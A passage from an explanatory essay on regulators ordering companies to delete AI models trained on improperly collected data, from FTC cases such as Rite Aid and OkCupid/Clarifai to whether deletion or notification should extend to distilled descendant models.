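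Gesser, Rubin and Gressel trace this kind of order to 2019, when the FTC told Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected without proper consent. Later cases involved WW International, Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. An order normally binds only the company it names, but Acuris' *FTC's Rite Aid Order* explains that the 2023 settlement extended the deletion requirement to third parties.

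A recent case shows how long the data can remain in use. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, about three million users' photographs. The FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate on 30 March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai, which the FTC hadn't accused of wrongdoing, certified on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs and the models trained on them. By then it had held the photographs for nearly 12 years.

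### Whether to pursue the descendants

The strongest reason to extend deletion to derived models is that companies could otherwise evade it. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, argues that a business shouldn't go on profiting from models built on data it had no right to use. If regulators made a company delete only the data, it could keep M1, the model trained on that data. If they made it delete M1 but not M1's descendants, it could distil M1 into M2 beforehand and keep M2.

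The objection to a rule covering models built "in part" on bad data is that it treats a model trained on one bad photograph among a hundred million like a model trained on nothing else. Applied to a whole family of models, the rule could destroy hundreds of useful ones, many made by people who knew nothing of the breach. The EDPB tells regulators to weigh the gravity of the breach, the risk to the people concerned, the amount of data, and the technical and financial feasibility of the remedy. It allows them to order the deletion of a whole model, but they should first consider less drastic measures, such as erasing part of the dataset. They can also take into account whether the developer could retrain the model.

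The objection to deletion seems right when the error is an honest scientific one. Destroying M1 and all its descendants because of trial A would retract far too much, especially while trials B and C still support the claim. The objection is much weaker against notification, which takes little effort and lets each maker test their own model. Deliberate misuse of data is different, because deletion is then partly meant to take away what the company gained.

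M1's developer may not know who has downloaded its weights or trained on its answers, so it can't contact them all. It could publish the notice in machine-readable form on M1's own page, much as one dataset directory put a warning on the page for the withdrawn Tiny Images collection. Programs could then check a model's listed parents and teachers for notices, as Zotero checks a reader's library for retracted papers. M2's makers would receive the warning only if they had recorded M1 as M2's teacher.
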